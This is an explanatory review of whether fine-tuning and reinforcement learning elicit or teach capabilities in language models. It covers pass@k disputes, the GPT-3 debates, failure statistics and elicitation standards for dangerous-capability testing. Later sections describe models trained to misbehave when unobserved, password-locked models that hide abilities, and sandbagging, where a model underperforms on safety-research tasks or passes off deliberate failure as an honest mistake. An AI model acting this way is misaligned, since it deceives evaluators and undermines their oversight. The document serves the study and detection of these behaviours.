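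One of the paper's toy models represents elicitation. A model has eight possible rules for a task and assigns each the same probability. Each rule gives a different answer to the first question, so the right answer has a probability of 1/8 and a loss of 3 bits. Only one rule fits that answer, so the loss on every later question is zero. The EDL is 3 bits, whether training uses one example or a thousand. If the questions had only two possible answers, with half of the remaining rules giving each, the model would need three questions to identify the rule, with a loss of 1 bit on each, and the EDL would still be 3 bits.

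Another toy model represents teaching. A task consists of K separate things to learn, each example shows one of them at random, and an answer costs Δ bits more if the model hasn't seen that item yet. The expected EDL is then approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

The table compares the eight rules with a task of 100 facts that cost 10 bits each when unknown and nothing when known.

| Examples | Eight rules: EDL | Per example | 100 facts: EDL | Per example |
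|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits | 0.3 | 5 bits | 0.5 |
| 179 | 3 bits | 0.02 | 534 bits | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3 bits | 0.003 | 1,000 bits | 1.0 |

In the second task, the first ten answers take about 95 bits to encode, but the model still fails on most new questions, so nearly all of those bits remain in the second term of the formula. EDL per example rises until the model has seen most of the facts and then falls, whereas with the eight rules it falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to tell teaching from elicitation.

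EDL has to be read alongside the improvement in the score, because a low EDL can also mean that training failed. EDL also depends on the training method, since the early answers add more to it when a model learns more slowly. A new answer format, such as "The answer is X", is easy to learn but can raise EDL at the start of training, so the researchers recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

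### How little training is enough

*Bits That Count* applies EDL to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that if a model already has an ability, a few bits, often from a single example, can recover a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model the ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits.

This would be circular if the researchers used the amount of information to decide which abilities were already there. Donoway and colleagues describe a companion experiment that avoids the problem, because the researchers knew the models had a relevant skill after teaching it to them. They first taught the models the skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then trained them on the target task. The earlier training cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to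 100, and the pattern changed from the one expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trained parameters instead of the number of examples. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most as much information as 400 characters of text, far too little to encode the ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. Some of the gain may still come from fixing the answer format, as it did on Kojima and colleagues' coin-flip task.

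Training that supplies little information can still teach a model something new rather than elicit what it already knows. A random four-digit code contains only about 13 bits, and a model can learn it from one example. The measure works best for broad abilities, which would take a lot of information to specify from scratch.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In 2023, Jain and colleagues looked inside small networks for the difference between revealing a capability and teaching it. They knew the networks' original abilities exactly, because they had built or trained them for simple, precisely defined tasks. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a minimal change on top, which they called a "wrapper", that made the ability seem to have changed. When an ability seemed to be gone, a little more training on a task that needed it quickly brought it back.

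This helps explain why so few examples or parameters can be enough. But the tasks were far simpler than what large models do, and a wrapper can only control abilities that pretraining has already produced. Researchers have since built larger test cases by hiding an ability behind a password, as in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025).

### Training a random part of a model

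In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a similar restriction to study a slightly different question, whether a model already tends to behave in a certain way. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the response. Under those prompts, for example, one copy stopped warning users about obvious risks. Each copy had a control that behaved well under every system prompt. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt, with 100 responses to each, did not distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls.

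The researchers then fine-tuned each pair on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, updating a random 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more than its control did. This works only with the right fraction, because training too few parameters teaches neither model anything, and training all of them teaches both models the behaviour, which removes the difference.

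To compare behaviours that differ in difficulty, Kane and colleagues divide the score after limited training by the score after training all the parameters. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code, and 0.00 each for lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search for harmful prompts had also found only the false claims.

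The method doesn't measure ability. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, relearned this behaviour almost fully when Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters in a small set of added weights. They had to train at least 25% to teach it to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can presumably write Greek, so the need to train more parameters here reflects a lack of inclination rather than inability. They also haven't compared the method with other auditing techniques under realistic conditions.

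### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The largest dispute over whether training elicits or teaches a capability concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind models that reason at length. A program marks each final answer right or wrong. Each mark carries at most 1 bit of information, while a written solution can carry thousands. But one pass through 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, could supply up to 272,000 bits, so the small amount of information in each mark doesn't rule out teaching.

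*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. It compared trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion weights. Both versions received the same prompt without demonstrations, which if anything put the base model at a disadvantage. The paper measured pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, for k up to 1,024 on some tests.

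The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

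| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much better at problem 1 but eliminated a rare success on problem 2. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find solutions more efficiently but adds no new reasoning. They found that a base model could solve nearly every problem its trained version could. Base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, although this check covered only two problems with 16 responses each.

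Distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, which suggests that distillation taught it new capabilities. The paper by Yue and colleagues was a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and has drawn several replies.

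### Lucky answers

With many attempts, a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get about 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64). Picking the right answer from 1,024 attempts supplies up to 10 bits of information, about as much as an AIME answer contains.

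Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Training helped little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and not at all on Minerva.

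A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. The researchers ran the model several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts themselves. It may still have marked down base-model solutions that skipped steps, because it had to judge completeness as well as correctness.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. The samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a lucky guess would almost never pass all the checks. Luck therefore explains part of the base models' success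 on AIME but little of it elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more likely on average, if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The theorem doesn't establish whether the reasoning is new. It is consistent with a model reasoning correctly once in 5,000 attempts before training and once in two afterwards, in which case training may only have made an existing solution more likely.

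### Problems gained and problems lost

A second reply is that pass@256 can fall even if the model learns to solve new problems, because it also stops solving some old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training normally samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied.

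Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

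A base model may be able to solve a problem even if it has failed repeatedly, as with the trivia questions that Yang and colleagues' models failed 128 times. A second batch of samples from the base model would probably solve some of the "unsolvable" problems.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is stronger evidence that training teaches a capability, but the teaching is unusual because the updates included no correct answers to these problems. They could only make wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for solutions the model could already produce.

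*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training struggles with problems the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. It argues that a curriculum can take models past this limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses more on problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer can, and recommends reporting their number alongside the final score.

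A third reply is that researchers stopped training too early or tested on subjects the models already knew well. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, cite an earlier result in which prolonged reinforcement learning increased the share of solvable problems on synthetic reasoning tasks. To find out why results differ, they ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The most common digit appeared about 16 times as often in pretraining as the rarest. Reinforcement learning on the common digits lowered pass@k. Training on the rare digits first raised it, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones.

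They offer this as an explanation for the conflicting results. A model that starts out weak has little to forget, so its gains on hard problems show up in pass@k. Developers have already trained models heavily on mathematics and programming, so in those areas the losses from forgetting can hide the gains. The explanation fits most of the evidence, though sorting ten digits is much simpler than solving competition problems.

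### What changes in a trained model's answers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that make a trained model better. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

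Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. That word contains no mathematics, so about a third of the gain from training didn't require any. It is less clear whether the rest did. A typical solution in this experiment had more than 6,000 tokens, so the 4% chosen by the trained model come to about 250, enough to give the base model a good deal of guidance. When the base model's own preferred token was used at such positions instead, pass@1 reached only 14.7%.

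Simply making the model's likely solutions likelier didn't reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that training does only that. A sampling method that does this without any training raised the same model's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for reinforcement learning, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Part of the failure on AIME may be technical, because the sampling method produced more unfinished and repetitive answers there.

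Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach the opposite conclusion by examining a model's internal representations. They planted mistakes in written reasoning and trained probes to detect them at 13 points during reinforcement learning. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so training didn't noticeably improve the model's internal representation of errors. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was already there. That is reasonable for the initial 94.5%, but it doesn't settle whether training revealed or taught the capability behind the 2.4-point gain.

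As of late 2026, researchers still disagree, but over a narrower question. Much of the gain on familiar mathematics comes from solutions that base models could already find. There is also evidence that training lets models solve problems they previously could not in less familiar areas. Nearly all of these experiments use open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they reveal little about the much longer training leading developers give their strongest models.

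### Which tests can tell

The best evidence that training reveals a capability comes from training that couldn't have taught it. Yang and colleagues' training on trivia questions about other facts meets this condition, as does training that involves only a hundred random parameters or the word "Alright". If the score still rises, and neither a better answer format nor better guessing explains the rise, the model already had the capability.

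Showing that further training taught an ability is harder than showing that it revealed one, because nobody can try every way of eliciting the ability from the original model. The most convincing experiments control what the model learned before the further training, as in the companion study on multiplication. With a public model whose training data is unknown, a tester can draw new samples from the versions before and after further training, count the problems gained and lost, and use tasks where guesses fail, such as programming. A gain that remains after these checks is good evidence that training made new problems solvable within the number of attempts sampled.

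The number of attempts remains a choice. Under plain sampling every possible text has some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write every correct solution, as would a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are within practical limits. (Their own sampling rule excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so under that rule some solutions really do have a probability of zero.)

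When solutions are long, an improvement in reliability can look like a new ability, even if the test allows a sensible number of attempts. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens, and a model has a 99% chance of choosing each one acceptably. It completes the solution about once in 23,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would find it only 1% of the time. If training raises the chance per token to 99.9%, the model succeeds in 37% of single attempts. A tester using pass@256 would conclude that training had taught the model to solve the problem, although it already chose each token acceptably 99% of the time. In such cases, how much data and computing power the improvement took is more informative than whether it is called elicitation or teaching.

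## What it takes to show that a model cannot do something

A model that fails a task hundreds of times may still succeed with another prompt, better tools or a few more attempts. But if no amount of failure counts as evidence, nobody can show that a model lacks an ability. Critics and users of GPT-3 argued about this in public soon after OpenAI announced the model in May 2020.

### The GPT-3 dispute of 2020

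In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis described several of GPT-3's mistakes in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another story, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the world.

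The writer Gwern posted a reminder to GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. In an essay on GPT-3, he compares testing it to giving a child an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. He traces most failures to four causes: too little room for text, a badly written prompt, tokens that hide the letters or digits a problem depends on, and random sampling. He considers that language models might be unable to do the task only after ruling these out.

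In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 results and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped every question that AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game running on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably. Gwern points out that GPT-3 solved about half of the questions that the game had failed.

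They also ran most prompts under two sampling rules, and for at least two of the article's six examples, the other rule gave an answer they counted as a success. In one example, GPT-3's answer under greedy decoding was to saw the door in half, and its answer at a temperature of 0.7 was to take the table apart.

Marcus and Davis had expected the objection about prompts. They showed that GPT-3 got the juice question right when a longer prompt asked it to choose between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture", but they gave it no credit because nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This unpredictability is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3's answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had no information about grape juice.

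One right choice between two options is weak evidence of knowledge, though, since guessing would be right half the time. One published comparison also favours the critics. With greedy decoding, the drinker ended up in hospital after adding bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after adding grape juice. GPT-3 may not have known which of these is safe, or it may have continued the sort of story in which such details lead to disaster, as Gwern's advice on prompts would suggest. Asking the two-option question about bleach as well would help to separate these explanations.

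### "Yo be real"

In another early test, Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with a prompt that described a conversation with a brilliant AI, which answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense ones. With two examples of nonsense questions in the prompt, GPT-3 began to reject such questions.

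*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of its errors were on questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

The 29 include a question about how hard drives work, which GPT-3 at first rejected. Both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 accepted the question once the tester added two sensible ones. GPT-3 also rejected sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples, such as "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", and the tester left these out of the total.

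Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sensible ones from nonsense. He tested it on about 25 questions with a new prompt that also allowed the reply "I don't know". GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but it gave the same answer for 7 April. Davis concluded that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably.

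Cammarata's prompt showed that Lacker's test had underestimated GPT-3, and Davis's questions showed that the improvement didn't extend very far. A third prompt could still improve GPT-3's answers to Davis's questions.

### When "it cannot" becomes untestable

By Gwern's standard, a model can do something if any prompt gets it to do it. A single success can confirm that such a prompt exists, but no number of failures can refute it, because there is always another prompt to try. Someone who blames every failure on the prompt can therefore never be proved wrong about what a model knows. Neither can a critic who attributes every success to luck or word-matching.

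Part of the solution is to limit which prompts count. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't. This definition rules out some objections, but as they acknowledge, showing that a model lacks a capability remains difficult because the prompt that works may be hard to find.

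A claim that a model cannot do something should also state what was tried, including the model version, the prompts, the sampling rule, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts. For example, "GPT-3 can't recognise nonsense" is almost impossible to test, but it is easy to test the claim that "this version of GPT-3, with these three prompts and greedy decoding, accepted most of these 15 nonsense questions". Anyone who finds a better prompt can then show how much the result depended on the original ones.

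The version matters because providers change their models. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports a retest of a question about an absurd correlation, which GPT-3 had earlier answered with nonsense about the prices of corn and krill. By March 2022, GPT-3 answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The question had been published, so contamination could also explain the better answer.

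The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can be better evidence of inability than a wrong answer. Gwern gave GPT-3 a growing number of examples of a parity task, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and the probabilities of the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal. A wrong answer can come from random sampling or an unclear question, but probabilities that barely change as examples are added suggest that GPT-3 learned nothing from them. This result covers only immediate answers, and a model that can first count the ones in writing may do better.

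A few negative claims need no sampling. A model whose training ended in 2020 can't have stored the result of a 2024 election, although it may guess correctly.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of success on each independent try. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with n failures at 95% confidence, a tester sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

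p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 0.99%. A model with a true success rate of 1% or more would succeed at least once in 300 attempts more than 95% of the time.

A model with a success rate at the 1% limit has a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. The table shows how many failures it takes to rule out success by someone who can make 1,000 attempts.

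| Tries, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 0.99% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

A tester therefore needs to make far more attempts than users will in order to rule out that any of them will succeed. For a product with millions of users, a tester cannot do this by sampling alone.

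The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, but repeated tries at temperature 0 are not. As a commenter points out in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a model can fail such a test every time even if sampling and ranking several answers would nearly always find the right one.

If a model tries 300 different questions once each and gets them all wrong, its average success rate across such questions is probably below 1%, but it might still solve a few other questions every time. If it always solves one question in 200 and never solves the others, a random set of 300 would contain none of the solvable ones about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22).

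The limit also applies only to the prompt, sampling rule and tools in the test. A tester could draw 300 prompts at random from a large collection and conclude from 300 failures that fewer than 1% of the collection works. But a person who wants a model to succeed reads the failed attempts and fixes what went wrong, rather than choosing prompts at random.

### Why safety tests need upper bounds

Developers can advertise a model's programming ability by pointing to its successes, but they have to argue from its failures if they want to release it on the grounds that it can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. A score that understates programming ability may lose the developer a sale, while one that understates the ability to help make a weapon could lead to a disaster.

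METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons in its guidelines (METR, 2024) for testing what a model could do with moderate improvement as well as what it does as supplied. Someone may steal the model or fine-tune it. Many users may each try different prompts and tools. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

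In METR's procedure, the tester first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The tester then improves the set-up on one set of tasks, scores the model on another, and reads the record of each failed run to find the cause.

- A spurious failure has an easy, general fix. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or handing in an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left. The tester must fix these or count the run as a success.
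- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. The tester tries to fix such failures on the practice tasks, but lets them stand on the final ones.
- A trade-off has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example. The tester may treat it as either of the above, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks.

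Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's results dramatically. METR would like another team to check this by trying to get better results. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and when it published them it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

The European Union has since made similar demands in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The code asks developers to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating a model. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds they expect users to combine with it. Test teams should get the version with the fewest safety restrictions, enough computing power for long and repeated runs,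 and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

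METR (November 2025) outlined a company safety framework, based on the code, that adds safety margins to test results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's demands with what eight developers report about their own tests. The measures it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all planned to use fine-tuning for elicitation.

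None of these standards produces a true upper bound on what a model can do. The code defines elicitation as work that helps measure the abilities that "can likely be attained", so someone could still find a better method later. That seems a sensible aim, because testers can match the efforts of a particular group of attackers but not every effort that anyone might make. The safety margin has to cover the difference, and its size should depend on how much improvements in method usually add to measured ability.

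### How much tools and larger budgets add

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, introduced a checklist for its own elicitation experiments in 2025. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist, which covers prompts, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several responses, and scaffolds in which copies of a model criticise each other's work. It requires a baseline and a pilot study, and researchers report both the methods that helped and those that didn't. AISI cites research that found gains from such techniques comparable to training a model with 5 to 20 times as much computing power, so a test with a plain prompt could make a model look much less capable than it is.

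More recent measurements vary how long a model may work. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an experiment with the security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at private cyber tasks, with a tool that condensed their earlier work to help them keep track of it. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the gain depends partly on the model, but AISI couldn't say precisely how much came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

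Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the tests to other subjects. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on two software benchmarks by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, by about 22%. With a budget of less than 30 million tokens, no model completed a particular simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

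The token budget also changes how advanced a model appears. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens.

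AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. In May 2026, it explained that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its narrow cyber tasks that it couldn't calculate this length. A capped score is useful for comparing models, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model can't do the tasks it failed.

AISI advises plotting a model's score against its budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, as it did for every model on the health benchmark HealthBench, the budget is probably not limiting the model. A level curve still isn't an upper bound on ability, because a better scaffold could raise the score again. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, so adding a new checking tool might be enough to raise it.

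A single long run is affordable, but the number of runs needed to establish a very low success rate is not. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. Showing that a model's success rate on one task is below about 1% takes 300 attempts, all of them failures, which would cost $3,000 at that price. Doing the same for 100 tasks would cost $300,000.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

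Testers usually can't tell whether their elicitation worked, because they don't know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by building models with a known hidden ability. They fine-tuned open models with 7 billion weights to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. An elicitation method then has to recover the good answers without the password. Testers can compare its score with the weak model's score and with the fine-tuned model's score when the password is given.

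A tester could try thousands of ordinary prompts at random without finding the password, and would conclude that the model was no better than the weak one.

Fine-tuning on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have elicited an ability the model already had. On MMLU, where each example supplies only an answer letter, it took a few hundred examples. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning helped quickly but never reached the level that the password produced, probably because the model couldn't imitate the example explanations well.

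Fine-tuning on solutions from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Fine-tuning on one type of problem often unlocked another, even when each had its own password. Fine-tuning on problems from outside the locked areas was much less effective.

The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When trained on solutions from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some safety tests, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

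A tester who lacks good solutions but can recognise right answers can use reinforcement learning. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but only if the model's visible answers were sometimes good enough to reward. In mathematics, the model imitated a weak model that almost never solved the problems, so there were few right answers to reward and the results were worse.

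The researchers did not measure how much prompting alone could recover. They consider their models a poor fit for that, because they made no special effort to prevent clever prompts from breaking the lock. They also list several reasons why real hidden abilities might be harder to elicit:

- The lock is a simple rule about a password, while real causes may depend on the context in complicated ways.
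- The researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well before locking them, which may have left the hidden behaviour unusually close to the surface.
- A real model may never produce a good answer by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.
- A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could also make the model resist fine-tuning.

To check whether fine-tuning had produced only a superficial lock, researchers trained very small models to be locked from the beginning. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but they all eventually unlocked.

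Despite these limits, locked models make negative results easier to interpret. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and elicitation finds nothing. If the method recovers the ability in 90% of locked models, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. If it recovers the ability in only half of them, the chance falls to 11%. These figures assume that real hidden abilities are as easy to find as planted ones, so the true chances are probably higher. METR's guidelines suggest this kind of check, along with running the whole procedure on a model whose abilities testers already know well.

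### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators say a model is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could. The EU code asks developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging as well as the risk of weak elicitation.

The code's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. A developer could also hide a model's abilities from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. But a model can underperform even when no evaluation is involved. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez, Ringer and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

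Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt presents them as ordinary programming, but only 20% when it presents them as safety research. Someone who saw only the second result would underestimate the model's success rate under the first description by a third. The gap alone wouldn't show that the model was trying to hide its abilities, because the description might affect its work for some other reason.

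Repeating a test doesn't correct for a model holding back. If a model holds back whenever a prompt describes safety research, 300 failures on such prompts all have the same cause, and they only put an upper bound on how often the model succeeds while holding back. METR's procedure has a related weakness. It relies on an attentive person to recognise spurious failures, such as refusals and giving up early, but a model can make a deliberate failure look like an honest mistake.

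Comparing a model's scores on matched tasks with different descriptions can reveal underperformance if the model performs at its full ability under at least one description. If it underperforms equally under all of them, the scores will match and the underperformance will go undetected. Fine-tuning on good solutions doesn't depend on finding the right description, and it worked on nearly all of the locked models. But someone has to write those solutions, which may be impossible when the model's abilities exceed those of the people testing it.
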